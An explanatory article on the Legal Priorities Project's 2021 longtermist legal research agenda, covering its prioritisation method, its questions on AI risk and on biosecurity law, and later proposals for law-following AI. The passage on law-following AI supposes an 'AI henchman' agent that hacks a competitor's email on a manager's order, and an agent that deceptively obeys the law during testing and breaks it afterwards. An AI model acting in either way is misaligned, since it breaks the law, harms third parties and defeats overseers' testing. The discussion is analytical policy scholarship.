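# The Legal Priorities Project's 2021 research agenda for longtermist legal scholarship

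## What the agenda is and how it chooses research questions

*Legal Priorities Research: A Research Agenda* is a guide for legal scholars who want to choose their topics by how much good the answers could do. The Legal Priorities Project (LPP), a nonprofit founded by researchers from Harvard, published it in January 2021. It contains an argument for this approach, a method for applying it, and a long list of research questions on artificial intelligence (AI), engineered diseases, political institutions, legal research itself, outer space and animals. The agenda is based on longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. For a legal scholar, this means caring about how laws affect people who will live centuries from now as well as people alive today.

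The method comes from effective altruism, a movement whose members try to use evidence to work out how a given amount of money or labour can do the most good. For *Existential Advocacy*, the legal scholar Bliss (2024) sat in on LPP's meetings and interviewed 53 people in and around it. Bliss writes that effective altruists began with global poverty and health, then turned to future generations, and later to law. Law students in the movement used to be told to take well-paid jobs and give the money away, and one interviewee summed up the old attitude as "litigation is useless, law is useless."

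### Authors, date and structure

The agenda has ten authors. Christoph Winter, who led LPP, is listed first, followed alphabetically by Renan Araújo, Nick Hollman, Eric Martínez, Cullen O'Keefe, Giuliana Rotola, Jonas Schuett, Jeff Sebo, Andrew Stawasz and Suzanne Van Arsdale. Schuett (2021) gave these names in *Legal Priorities Research*, an Effective Altruism Forum post announcing the agenda on 6 January 2021. The legal research blog beSpacific reproduces a citation with the same names and the date 7 January.

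Some listings mistakenly name Matthijs Maas, a scholar of AI governance, as a co-author. The agenda only cites Maas's work, such as a paper on arms control for military AI. The confusion probably comes from Maas's later work at LPP. Maas joined in 2022, and LPP, now called the Institute for Law and AI, has several of Maas's 2023 reports on its publications page.

*Legal Priorities Research: A Research Agenda* (Winter, Schuett, Martínez and colleagues, 2021) has three parts. Part 1 argues that legal scholars should set priorities (Section 1) and consider the long-term effects of laws and legal research when they do (Section 2), then describes how to decide which problems to work on and how to tackle them (Section 3). Part 2 applies this to four "cause areas", or broad problems that compete for the same effort. These are AI, synthetic biology and biological risk, institutional design, and "meta-research",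 which is research on how to choose and conduct legal research. A typical question in this last area is whether a scholar should concentrate on international, comparative or national law.

Part 3 covers space governance and animal law. Both meet the authors' criteria, but the authors wanted more research before comparing them precisely with the other areas and left open whether to promote them in a later version. The Legal Priorities Project reported a new chapter of the agenda in 2022. An appendix points to related work in philosophy, economics, psychology, macrohistory and political science.

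Most subsections of the AI section briefly describe a problem, list questions about it, often a dozen or more, and then give two reading lists, one of academic literature and one of "informal discussion", mostly blog and forum posts. The agenda acknowledges that many of its projects are too broad for a single paper and would need narrowing first.

### Longtermism and three kinds of risk

LPP presented its work as a branch of global priorities research, which uses philosophy and economics to compare the world's problems and judge which most deserve limited resources. The Global Priorities Institute's *Philosophy Research Agenda* (2024) opens with the long-term future and also covers welfare, decision theory and what to do when one is unsure which moral theory is right. In an interview for Hear This Idea's *Christoph Winter on the Legal Priorities Project* (2021), Winter called legal priorities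 research an applied subfield of global priorities research. He explained that LPP looked for the biggest problems in the world, rather than the biggest problems in the law, and then asked what the law could do about them.

Longtermism comes in more and less demanding versions. "Strong longtermism", as the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill describe it, is the view that the most important thing about any action today is its effect on the far future. Most of the people Bliss interviewed were uncertain or sceptical about this version. According to Bliss, the agenda bases the protection of future generations mainly on utilitarianism, which judges actions by the well-being they produce, but also on deontology, which starts from duties, and virtue ethics, which starts from character. A reader who rejects utilitarianism therefore still has some reason to support the agenda.

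The agenda's rankings depend heavily on three kinds of risk. An *existential risk* is one that, if realized, would wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Winter and colleagues take this definition from a 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. It also covers outcomes in which everyone survives, such as a tyranny that never ends.

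A *suffering risk* is a risk of suffering on an astronomical scale, far beyond all the suffering on Earth so far. A *pleasure risk*, the agenda's own term, is the risk that pleasure on such a scale never comes about. The agenda gives the example of AI creating enormous wealth that a few firms capture. If that first distribution proves hard to undo, humanity could lose a large part of what it might have had, even if nobody dies or ends up worse off than today.

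These categories overlap, which is a drawback. David Althaus and Lukas Gloor had already objected, in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, that Bostrom's definition groups futures full of suffering with futures that have nobody in them. The difference matters a great deal when ranking research questions. A scholar who cares most about humanity's survival will favour laws that make extinction less likely, but one who dreads a vast, miserable future more than an empty one may rank that work lower, since only a surviving civilisation can suffer. Separate names for the risks at least let the two scholars see where they disagree. People also disagree about pleasure risks, which matter only to those who think it is a loss when happy lives never begin.

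### The argument for ranking research questions

Winter and colleagues begin by observing that quality of life has improved fairly steadily, as each generation has inherited knowledge and institutions from the last. They think this progress could stop. Nuclear weapons were the first human invention to threaten everyone's existence, and newer technologies may be more dangerous. They cite the COVID-19 pandemic as evidence that institutions lag behind science. Researchers sequenced the virus's genome within days and soon had a vaccine, yet most governments and international bodies failed to contain the spread. They therefore think people alive now may have unusual power over whether later generations live at all, and how well.

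Some threats are also much larger than others. Toby Ord, the Oxford philosopher whose book *The Precipice* the agenda relies on, roughly estimated the chance that each would cause an existential catastrophe within a century. Bliss reports his estimates as 1 in 10 for AI, 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics, 1 in 1,000 each for nuclear war and climate change, and 1 in 10,000 for natural pandemics. If those figures are even roughly right, a scholar who picks among these topics by taste or habit may be giving up most of the good the work could do.

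The agenda's evidence on whether legal scholars choose questions this way is mainly about what research is missing. The agenda reports "surprisingly little legal research" on the long-term implications of AI, and the exceptions it lists come from only a handful of writers, including O'Keefe, who co-wrote the agenda. For practising lawyers, Bliss cites a 2008 article by Deborah Rhode, which found that only 14% of public interest law organisations went through extensive formal processes when making decisions.

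Academic lawyers already have standards for scholarship. *Making the Implicit Quality Standards and Performance Expectations for Traditional Legal Scholarship Explicit* recommends judging a work by whether its question is original and significant, whether its reasoning is sound, and whether it is persuasive overall. Conaghan's *Legal research and the public good* describes how British research assessment increasingly rewards work that serves the public. LPP wanted scholars to compare the importance of topics as well, because a scholar could meet all these standards without asking whether a different topic would have mattered a hundred times more.

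People who do not exist yet cannot vote, and as Winter said on the Hear This Idea podcast, they have no lobby either, so elected legislators have little reason to look after them. The agenda concludes that scholars should give weight to future people's interests when choosing what to study, and should rank possible projects by their likely effect on the long run.

The weakest step in the reasoning so far is inferring that legal scholars should work on a problem because it is enormous. Plenty of people may already be working on it, or legal scholarship may be unable to affect it. The agenda's method is supposed to account for both possibilities.

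### Importance, neglectedness and tractability

Effective altruists compare problems by three factors, which Bliss explains as LPP used them. Importance is how many people a problem affects and how badly. Neglectedness is how little attention it gets, which matters because the first few people to work on a problem usually achieve more than the thousandth. Tractability is how feasible it is to make progress without doing equal harm elsewhere. Bliss traces these factors to the 2015 book *Doing Good Better*, in which MacAskill also has readers ask what would have happened if they had not acted.

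In the movement at large, people often write the factors as a product:

$$\frac{\text{good done}}{\text{extra researcher}}=\frac{\text{good done}}{\text{\% of problem solved}}\times\frac{\text{\% of problem solved}}{\text{\% more resources}}\times\frac{\text{\% more resources}}{\text{extra researcher}}$$

The fractions on the right are importance, tractability and neglectedness, in that order. The middle terms cancel, leaving how much good one more person would do, which is what a scholar wants to know. This is the general formula, not LPP's own. Bliss says LPP's priorities came out of long group discussions, including a three-day retreat.

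As an invented example, suppose that solving 1% of problem A is worth 100 units of good and solving 1% of problem B is worth 40. For either problem, a 1% increase in resources solves another 0.2% of it. A has 100 researchers and B has 10, so adding one researcher increases A's resources by 1% and B's by 10%.

| Invented case | Importance | Tractability | Neglectedness | Good from one more researcher |
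|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem A | 100 | 0.2 | 1 | 20 |
| Problem B | 40 | 0.2 | 10 | 80 |
| Problem B, if progress is ten times harder | 40 | 0.02 | 10 | 8 |

Although B is less important, an additional researcher would achieve four times as much there as on A, because so few people work on B. If B turned out to be ten times harder to make progress on, A would be the better choice. The two would be equal if B's tractability were 0.05, a quarter of the original guess. B's advantage also shrinks as more researchers join. Once B has 40, adding another increases the number by only 2.5%, which yields 20 units, the same as for A. The formula is therefore useful for ranking the next researcher's options, but gives little guidance on how a whole profession should divide its work.

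LPP's own choices also depended on tractability. In the early part of Bliss's study, LPP concentrated on engineered pandemics because they could kill enormous numbers of people, governments were paying little attention, and lawsuits over unsafe laboratories seemed a practical way to reduce the risk. The team thought AI was just as serious and neglected but less tractable. It moved towards AI when new opportunities for legal and political action appeared.

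The team applied the same thinking to small decisions. When it considered commenting on a United Nations declaration on future generations, members debated at length whether their comments would lead to changes that would not happen otherwise, and how else they could use the time.

### How well the method holds up

A product is only as reliable as its least reliable factor, and the long-run estimates are unreliable. Ord put the total chance of an existential catastrophe this century at 1 in 6. Bliss notes that MacAskill, also a longtermist, suggested a figure that is probably below 1%. That is a more than sixteenfold difference, and it directly affects the estimate of importance. Winter and colleagues tell readers to take such estimates "with a grain of salt" and not to rely on the precise figures, but they hold that the experts' estimates are high enough for the risks to deserve serious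 attention.

A probability "high enough to take seriously" is a good reason for somebody to work on a problem, but a much weaker reason to rank AI above, say, nuclear war. The agenda supports its choice of AI by citing what it calls a general consensus in prioritisation research, but its three sources come from 80,000 Hours, Open Philanthropy and the Center on Long-Term Risk. All three organisations are part of effective altruism or closely tied to it, so they are not independent of one another.

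The size of the future makes the problem worse. Bliss mentions an estimate of perhaps 10<sup>16</sup> future human lives. On that estimate, an article that lowers the chance of extinction by one in a billion has an expected value of ten million lives, while one that lowers it by one in a quadrillion has an expected value of ten. Nobody can tell these two articles apart, and the whole case for writing one of them depends on the difference.

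Longtermists have a partial answer to this. They argue that the effects of most actions fade or become untraceable, but extinction and permanent dystopia do not, so preventing either has a lasting effect by definition. That seems right, but it leaves open whether a piece of legal scholarship prevents either.

That step is hard to check even in hindsight. *Legal scholarship*, a post about whether to evaluate legal papers for their impact, gives the best-known success story. In 1890 Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis published an article that first set out a right to privacy, and in 1965 the US Supreme Court drew on such a right when it ruled that states could not ban contraception for married couples. The case shows that an article can be very influential, but the ruling came 75 years later, and a citation in a judgment is not enough to tell whether the judges would have reached the same result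 another way.

More systematic attempts have not got far. The Unjournal, an organisation that commissions public evaluations of research, considered adding law. *Curating and evaluating high-impact legal research* (David Reinstein and The Unjournal, 2026) reported that the organisation had not gone ahead, mainly because it was still looking for an established legal scholar to help lead the work. The Unjournal's *Legal Scholarship Candidates*, a prototype dashboard, automatically finds and ranks papers that might deserve evaluation, but it does not measure what those papers changed.

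Tractability decided both the invented example and LPP's own change of course, and it is the factor on which legal scholars have the least data. Expert opinion is not an obvious substitute for that data. Winter told Hear This Idea that when LPP surveyed legal academics, they rated environmental law as better able to protect future generations than law as a whole, even though environmental law is part of that whole.

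Other critics object to the values rather than the arithmetic. Bliss points to essays by Kieran Setiya and Émile Torres, and describes a wave of hostile press in late 2022 after the fall of Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency billionaire who had pledged much of his fortune to reducing existential risk. Critics commonly charged that worrying about remote catastrophes draws attention away from existing injustice and suffering, and suits wealthy donors from the technology industry. Legislators make a milder version of the complaint when they ask how they can think about extinction when they face so many more immediate problems.

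The agenda's focus on the long term involves a trade-off, because the benefits of such work are harder to check. Bliss cites an estimate by the charity evaluator GiveWell that certain health programmes in Guinea save a life for about $4,500. A donor can check that estimate at least roughly, but no one can check a corresponding estimate for a law review article about the twenty-second century.

Bliss thinks the press coverage rested on a shallow and inaccurate view of these advocates, and found that the people at LPP consistently cared about those alive today, who would also die in a pandemic or a war. Bliss had joined LPP's strategy discussions by then, and says the rapport probably coloured the findings. Still, a law that makes laboratories safer protects present people as well as future ones, and a critic of longtermism could support it for the sake of present people alone. The interests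 of present and future people overlap less on questions such as how to prevent suffering among artificial minds that do not yet exist.

Another doubt is whether lawyers can speak for future people. Their lack of a vote is a reason for somebody to consider their interests, but a lawyer in 2021 cannot infer from it what they will want, and values have changed a great deal over past centuries. Some of Bliss's interviewees refused to say that they "represent" future generations for this reason, since a lawyer ordinarily takes instructions from a client. Others answered that any generation will want to survive and have its basic needs met, and that the safest course is to avoid irreversible choices so that later people can decide for themselves. This argument is persuasive for preventing extinction, but it offers much less guidance on how to divide the wealth from AI, because people disagree about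 what a good outcome would be.

Winter and colleagues write that choosing the most important projects involves "high degrees of both normative and empirical uncertainty" and that their criteria only partly account for it. They say they set out their assumptions so that other scholars could challenge them. In the interview with Hear This Idea, Winter said that LPP concentrated on future generations, but that "prioritization itself does not require that." Scholars can rank problems by other values, provided they are explicit about their method and assumptions.

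The concession matters because it separates the agenda's method from its list of problems. Someone who cares only about people alive now can agree that legal scholars should compare problems before choosing one, apply the same three factors, and arrive at a list headed by tenancy law or access to medicines. But they cannot accept much of LPP's list, which depends on giving the far future heavy weight and on trusting someone's guess about how much the law can affect it.

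## The questions on artificial intelligence

AI is the first problem the agenda covers, in Section 4. The section deals with existential risks, suffering risks, the sharing of AI's benefits, and meta-research. Winter and colleagues published the agenda almost two years before ChatGPT appeared, so many of the systems they had in mind did not exist yet.

To justify its attention to AI, the agenda cites Ord's 1-in-10 estimate for AI. It also cites Robert Wiblin of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, who put the chance of a serious AI catastrophe within a century at 1% to 10%, and a survey of AI safety and governance researchers with similar results. All these figures date from 2020 or earlier, and the agenda's warning about precise numbers applies to them. The survey needs particular caution because it was still an unpublished manuscript and one of its three authors, Schuett, also co-wrote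 the agenda.

### Accidents, misuse and structural risks

Winter and colleagues sort existential risks from AI by how the harm comes about, following a 2019 article by Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe. An accident is unintended harmful behaviour by an AI system. Misuse means using a system to cause harm. Structural risks arise when AI changes the conditions under which people and states make decisions, for instance by making a war more likely. They can overlap with the other two. For example, a race between companies may lead one of them to skip a safety test and so cause an accident.

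Many of the questions about accidents concern ordinary regulation. Lawmakers need a definition of AI that covers dangerous systems but not ordinary software such as spreadsheets, and they must decide whether to create a new agency. Strict European rules might spread around the world because companies find it cheaper to follow one standard everywhere, which the legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the Brussels effect. Countries might instead weaken their safety rules to compete for AI companies. The agenda leaves open which is more likely.

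A more unusual question is whether existing criminal law already covers conduct that raises the risk of an existential accident. The agenda gives the example of Section 221 of the German Criminal Code, which punishes a person who puts someone in a helpless situation and so exposes them to a danger of death or serious injury. That offence seems a poor fit because it requires a victim in real danger, whereas a reckless developer might slightly raise the risk of death for everyone on Earth. Offences such as drunk driving avoid this problem by banning risky conduct whether or not it endangers anyone in a given case. But a legislature would then have to specify the risky conduct, and the agenda notes that researchers disagree about why AI might be an existential risk.

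The agenda also asks how well liability can prevent such accidents. Liability makes a company pay after it has caused harm. The threat of having to pay is a weaker deterrent if the damage would exceed everything the company owns, and it is no deterrent if nobody would survive to sue.

Misuse could come from terrorists or governments. For terrorists, the agenda asks whether the law should restrict dangerous scientific knowledge and whether constitutions would allow that. For governments, the concern is surveillance good enough to suppress opposition permanently, and the agenda asks whether to ban some techniques outright, as San Francisco and Boston had begun to do with facial recognition. It also asks when stronger state surveillance would be justified because it reduces other risks. Both questions about surveillance are fair, but the answers conflict, because governments can use a system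 that finds bioterrorists to find dissidents too.

The same section also covers courts run by AI. Human judges gradually adapt the law as society changes. AI judges might keep applying old values and resist change, which the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof calls technological-legal lock-in. An authoritarian government could exploit this. Winter and colleagues want scholars to weigh this danger against the benefits of AI judges, such as easier access to justice, and to work out how to preserve the separation of powers.

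The structural questions concern war and competition. Nuclear deterrence depends on each side being able to strike back after an attack, so striking first might become tempting if AI could locate the other side's hidden weapons. The agenda asks how effective treaties are at banning particular uses of AI, and whether the operators of autonomous weapons can be criminally responsible for what the weapons do.

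Competitors who expect a huge advantage from finishing first may also neglect safety. Possible remedies include minimum standards, audits, certificates, and contracts in which developers promise to act responsibly. The agenda also asks when it would be better if governments did not know that someone was developing advanced AI. The worry is that governments, once they realise how powerful it is, will try to take control of it and that tensions between countries such as the US and China will grow.

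### Suffering, wealth and timing

Winter and colleagues call suffering risks from AI "highly neglected", especially in law, and describe three ways they could arise. In a "near miss", a powerful system has almost the right goal. A system told to create as many happy minds as possible might create vast numbers of minds with depression or anxiety. As with accidents, the law could help ensure that developers align their systems properly.

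"Mind crime", a term from Bostrom, means making artificial minds suffer as a by-product of something useful, such as a simulation of evolution. Scholars would need to say when an artificial mind deserves legal protection and what the law should do while nobody knows whether it can suffer. The agenda suggests looking to the debate on animal welfare for guidance.

Some systems might also cause suffering on purpose, for example to carry out a threat, if training rewarded traits resembling sadism. The authors propose only wider extortion laws and treaties against such threats, and they admit it is otherwise unclear what the law could do.

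The questions about wealth are closer to ordinary legal practice. The best-known proposal is the Windfall Clause, which O'Keefe and colleagues at Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI set out in 2020. Companies that voluntarily sign it make a binding promise to donate a meaningful part of their profits if advanced AI brings them an unprecedented windfall, defined as profits larger than a substantial fraction of the world's economic output. That output is now more than $100 trillion a year, so a 1% threshold would be over $1 trillion.

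Such a promise costs little while the profits look remote, so companies might make it. But by the time the money was due, a company would be rich enough to fight the clause for years, and perhaps powerful enough to ignore a court. The agenda's reading list also includes a manuscript on antitrust objections to the clause.

Other questions concern monopoly prices and the control of companies. If a few firms dominate AI, regulators might use competition law against them or set their prices, as they do for electricity suppliers, but either could discourage innovation. A company's employees could also unionise, and its shareholders could try to replace the board. A further question is which of these tools would make a company take safety seriously.

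On intellectual property, the agenda raises the concern that companies will protect AI as a trade secret. Unlike patents and copyrights, a trade secret may never expire, so the public might never get cheap copies. Secrecy might also make it hard for auditors to inspect the system. The agenda also asks whether developers infringe copyright when they train AI on other people's work. For this question, it cites a comment that OpenAI sent to the US Patent and Trademark Office in 2019, which O'Keefe co-wrote.

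Some of the meta-research questions are about when to regulate. Regulating early could provoke a backlash or leave behind rules that suit the wrong technology, but if regulators wait, dangerous systems may arrive before the rules do. One compromise is to take steps now that make later regulation easier, such as creating a public register with details of potentially harmful systems. Winter and colleagues also note that many people try to predict progress in AI, but few if any try to predict how the law will affect it. They suggest studying how law shaped earlier technologies that spread through the whole economy.

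### Can law stand in for an AI's values?

To align an AI system with human values, people have to choose the values and then make the system act on them reliably. Winter and colleagues hope legal research can help with the choice. One option is to combine the ethical views of a whole society, but then someone must decide whose views count and how to merge them. Legislatures already do a version of this. Winter and colleagues therefore ask how far "the law itself" could be a proxy for desirable values.

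Two of them, O'Keefe and Winter, took up the question again four years later. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Law-Following AI* that developers should build AI agents to refuse illegal actions, even when their users order them. They define an "AI agent" as a system that can do anything on a computer as competently as a human expert. They say the article partly develops informal posts that O'Keefe published in 2022.

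Suppose a manager tells such an agent to win a contract, and the surest way is to break into a competitor's email. An agent that only serves the manager's wishes, which O'Keefe and colleagues call an "AI henchman", will do it if the manager approves and the chance of getting caught is low. An agent with ethical rules from its developer may refuse, but it may also refuse lawful requests that the developer dislikes. A law-following agent refuses to hack the email but tries every lawful way to win the contract.

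The proposal requires a change in the law, because legal duties currently apply to people and to organisations that act through people. O'Keefe and colleagues would make AI agents "legal actors", which can owe duties without having any rights. The reverse already exists in law, since young children have rights but few duties. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, pointed to a type of entity in Spanish law as an existing analogue to such an actor.

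Developers and users would remain responsible for making sure their agents follow the law. Courts could hold them liable after an agent breaks it, but O'Keefe and colleagues doubt that this is enough. Illegal conduct by a capable agent may be hard to detect, and legal immunities often protect governments from lawsuits. They would therefore require agents to pass a test of whether they obey the law before being deployed in sensitive government work. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) make the same case for a wider audience in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*. Human officials sometimes refuse unlawful orders, and they worry that this protection would be lost in a government staffed by AI agents that carry out such orders.

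O'Keefe and colleagues argue that the rules should come from law rather than ethics because elected legislators make law, whereas a small group of employees chooses an AI company's values. They cite the controversy of early 2024, when Google's Gemini drew racially diverse German soldiers from 1943 and refused to draw white couples. People also agree more about where to find the law than about where to find the right ethics, and courts can settle disputes over what the law means.

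This is a partial yes to the agenda's question. The law can set a minimum standard, but it can't fully replace good values. O'Keefe and colleagues say that many immoral acts are legal and that AI agents may need other constraints too.

### Objections to law-following AI

Many crimes require intent, and critics doubt that an AI system can intend anything. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that intention, for legal purposes, may be little more than a plan or disposition to bring something about, which a machine could have without feelings. They add that courts can ask which way of attributing mental states best protects the public, without resolving the metaphysics. This seems workable for intent, though they concede that negligence may be harder to judge.

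A critic raised another objection in the comments on *Law-Following AI 1*, one of O'Keefe's early posts, arguing that an AI that follows human preferences will already obey any law that is obviously good in all circumstances. This is true only if the person giving the orders has decent preferences, and the AI henchman is dangerous because it does exactly what a bad person wants.

*Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law* (2026) lists three other likely objections: that law is flawed, incomplete and burdensome. O'Keefe and colleagues respond to the objection about burdens by limiting their proposal. They care most about constitutional rights, serious crimes and basic tort law, would let AI agents take some legal risk, and are unsure whether to require law-following agents outside government at all.

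Flawed law is a more serious problem. The argument from legitimacy depends on a democracy with independent courts. In a dictatorship, AI agents that rigorously followed the law would enforce the dictator's decrees without the reluctance that human officials sometimes show. The agenda's concern about permanent authoritarian rule applies here, and the 2025 article, which is mostly about the United States, does little to address it.

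Even in a democracy, unclear law is difficult for an AI agent to follow. The agent could predict how a court would rule and act accordingly, but courts hardly ever rule on some of the rules that bind a government. The prediction must also ignore the agent's own power to bribe a judge or hide evidence. And if millions of agents follow the latest ruling, a single judge could change the behaviour of all of them overnight. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest giving such cases to panels of judges picked at random from around the country.

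None of this solves the technical half of the alignment problem. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that current training methods often fail and may fail worse with more capable systems. If developers cannot reliably make an agent follow its user's wishes, they cannot reliably make it follow the criminal code either. A deceptive agent might also obey the law during testing and break it afterwards. O'Keefe and colleagues base their case on crimes and abuses of power by AI agents rather than on human extinction, so they say less about the existential accidents that prompted the agenda's question.

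### From obeying laws to borrowing legal methods

*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) treats obedience to law as one of three ways law could help with alignment. O'Keefe also contributed to this paper.

The paper also calls for AI systems to use lawyers' methods of interpretation. Developers give their models written principles such as "uphold fairness", with few examples of what the words require. Judges have long used precedents and rules of interpretation to apply similarly vague texts to new cases. The paper cites a recent study that tried such rules on the principles developers use to train models.

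The remaining idea is to copy legal relationships. The law of agency, which governs people who act on behalf of others, includes rules for when an employee should ask the employer for clarification and when the employee should delegate work. An AI agent that delegates work to other AI agents needs rules for the same situations. These methods go well beyond the agenda's question, because a developer could use them even if the content of the law were a poor guide to good behaviour.

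Kolt and colleagues are more specific than the 2025 article about what researchers should measure. They want tests of whether an agent obeys the law when nobody has mentioned it, such as whether it avoids fraud when writing an advertisement or respects copyright when building a website. Most existing tests check whether a model knows the law, for example by giving it bar exam questions. The few that test compliance cover narrow areas such as EU data protection. Testers must also decide whose law applies if the user, the developer and the server are in different countries.

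According to *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026), more than forty people from law, computer science and related fields met in August 2025 to discuss the idea. The proceedings are not meant to state a consensus.

### Where the law stands in late 2026

Lawmakers have given a first answer to the question of which AI systems should be subject to safety rules. The EU's AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many tasks. It presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations, and its developer must then assess and reduce the risks. These duties began to apply in August 2025, and the Act's timetable allowed the European Commission to start fining developers a year later. A computing threshold is easy to check, but it could miss a dangerous model whose developers found a way to train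 it with less computing.

The United States had no comparable federal statute when Kolt and colleagues wrote in January 2026, but California had passed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. The risks it covers include a model doing something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. O'Keefe and colleagues quote a draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which similarly named "lawlessness" as a tendency that developers should consider. Both texts compare AI conduct with human legal duties, but they put the obligations on developers. Kolt and colleagues note that AI systems do not yet count as legal actors.

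US law on training AI models with copyrighted work remains unsettled. In June 2025 two federal judges in California ruled that Anthropic and Meta had made fair use of books when they trained their models, though one of them, Vince Chhabria, wrote that such training would often be illegal. Courts have ruled against ROSS Intelligence, which used summaries from the legal database Westlaw to build a competing search tool rather than a text generator. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with copyright law and to publish a summary of their training data.

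### A second list of questions, from 2024

A separate group of legal scholars published its own research agenda, *Open Questions in Law and AI Safety*, three years after LPP's (Arbel, Copus and colleagues, 2024). More than 20 legal scholars, policy experts and AI safety specialists met in San Francisco in August 2023 and drew up the list of questions. The paper does not mention the 2021 agenda.

Both groups nevertheless ask many of the same questions, including when to regulate, how to define the systems that the rules cover, whether liability can prevent large-scale harm, and how to spread the benefits of AI. Arbel and colleagues also discuss how law relates to alignment. They describe alignment as a version of the principal-agent problem, the difficulty of getting someone who acts for you to serve your interests.

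The lists differ most in how they are organised. Winter and colleagues start from a catastrophe and ask what law could do about it, so a tax lawyer has to search for relevant questions. Arbel and colleagues sort most of their questions by field of law, including five on tax. They also deal more closely with American constitutional law, asking, for instance, whether the government would owe compensation if it shut down a dangerous model in an emergency. Another of their questions is whether an agreement between companies to pause development would break antitrust law. An American court is more likely to face either question soon than one about a treaty against threats by sadistic machines.

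The newer list is also narrower. Arbel and colleagues define safety concerns as large-scale harm to human life, limb and freedom, and their list includes nothing about the suffering of artificial minds. They ask whether some AI systems should be liable for harm, as corporations are, but not whether the law should protect AI systems from harm by people.

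## The questions on biology, institutions, space and animals

After AI, the agenda's next subject is synthetic biology, which applies engineering methods to living things. Researchers hope it will yield new medicines, fuels, materials and crops. But someone could also use it to make a disease far worse than any found in nature, or could release one by accident.

Winter and colleagues again rely on Ord's estimates, which make engineered pandemics (1 in 30) roughly 330 times as likely as natural ones (1 in 10,000) to cause an existential catastrophe within a century. They infer from this gap that scholars should concentrate on risks from human activity. They also cite an informal survey at a 2008 conference in Oxford, where the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 2% for engineered pandemics and 0.05% for natural ones.

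The ratio in that survey is only 40, and Ord claims only that his estimates are of the right order of magnitude. But the ranking could hold despite large errors. If Ord's figure for engineered pandemics were ten times too high, they would still be about 33 times as likely as natural ones to end in catastrophe. A shared bias is harder to rule out, because both sets of figures come from people who already took such risks seriously.

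### Preventing a release

Even laboratories with the strictest containment make mistakes. The agenda suggests that they could learn from how airlines report accidents, and asks whether criminal law or civil liability could make them more careful. On Hear This Idea, Winter gave the example of someone who burns down an empty house and may be punished for risking that somebody was inside. A similar offence would suit a laboratory that ran reckless experiments but happened to harm nobody.

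Certification and institutional oversight cover universities and companies, but cheaper tools increasingly let people work outside these institutions. Winter and colleagues ask what professional norms could do about this. They also point out that hardly anyone has compared biosafety rules across countries or worked out which ones are effective. Such a comparison is one of the agenda's more practical suggestions, because a comparative lawyer could start on it without settling any question about the far future.

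In biology, as in AI, some true information is dangerous to publish. The agenda asks whether export controls, secrecy rules or journal policies could contain it. AI has since complicated the question, because journal policies don't stop people from using AI to find existing harmful information or to generate new harmful information. Walsh (2023), in *Why AI for biological design should be regulated differently than chatbots*, argues that rules for chatbots should prevent the first, and rules for specialised biological design tools the second.

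Legislators also have to choose between lists and general definitions. The US government keeps a list of dangerous agents and toxins, which it reviews at least every two years. With a list, scientists know exactly what is covered, but new inventions are left out until the list is updated. General wording covers new inventions but is harder to enforce. In a treaty, vague wording can also lead governments to suspect one another and start defensive programmes of their own.

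### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention, the 1972 treaty that bans biological weapons, permits work for peaceful purposes, but almost any research has a plausible peaceful purpose. The treaty has no mandatory system for verifying compliance or enforcing the ban. Governments are supposed to exchange information about their research every year, but Winter and colleagues say those that don't face few consequences, if any.

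The Chemical Weapons Convention is much stricter than the biological treaty. Its members must destroy all the chemical weapons and production sites they declare, under strict verification, and may face "challenge inspections". Like the biological treaty, however, it has the weakness of defining the weapons it bans by their intended purpose.

Copying the chemical treaty's inspections would not be enough for biological weapons. Biological work needs no large plant and uses ordinary equipment with many legitimate uses, so an inspector could record everything in a laboratory and still not know what it was for. Nuclear weapons, by comparison, require highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which give off detectable radiation, and expensive facilities that are difficult to hide.

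Winter and colleagues therefore ask which measures would reduce existential risk the most, even if nobody can strictly verify compliance. Greater transparency is one possibility, but if it is voluntary, the governments that worry other countries most are the least likely to take part. The treaty has also had financial trouble. In 2018 a group of non-governmental organisations called it "in a precarious state" because some members had not paid their share.

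The agenda asks whether investigators' evidence about who was responsible for a release would stand up in court. Forensic methods are less reliable for biological weapons than for chemical or nuclear ones, so a case may depend on witnesses and intelligence reports. Better forensics could also delay the response to an accident, because a laboratory that expects to be caught and blamed has a reason to conceal it.

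### Responding to outbreaks and sharing the benefits

The 330-fold gap in Ord's estimates matters less for the questions on response, because surveillance, vaccines and spare hospital capacity help against any pandemic, natural or engineered. A scholar who distrusts those estimates can still work on these questions.

Many of the questions on biology are about money and authority. The World Bank discontinued its fund for pandemic emergencies, and the agenda asks what should replace it and what should trigger a payment. The trigger is hard to draft because if it is too strict, the money arrives after the disease has spread, and if it is too loose, the fund pays for outbreaks that would have died out by themselves. Scholars could also clarify which agency is in charge within a country, when it may impose a quarantine, and how far privacy law allows contact tracing.

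The remaining questions on biology concern who benefits. Patents matter more here than in AI. Governments could force patent holders to license their inventions, or reward neglected research, as the US Orphan Drug Act of 1983 does for rare diseases. The Nagoya Protocol, an international agreement, lets countries claim a share of the benefits from genetic material found on their territory. When the agenda came out, there was no consensus on whether the protocol covered digital records of genetic sequences. If it does not, a company could work from the digital record without having to share any benefits with the country.

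Winter and colleagues connect these questions to the far future through pleasure risks, arguing that a bad distribution could permanently deprive humanity of much of its potential. This seems doubtful for patents, since they usually expire after about 20 years. The argument is stronger for the agenda's questions about new kinds of beings, such as animals with human brain tissue, because a society that denied such beings legal protection at the start might never reconsider.

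### Institutions and the choice of legal tools

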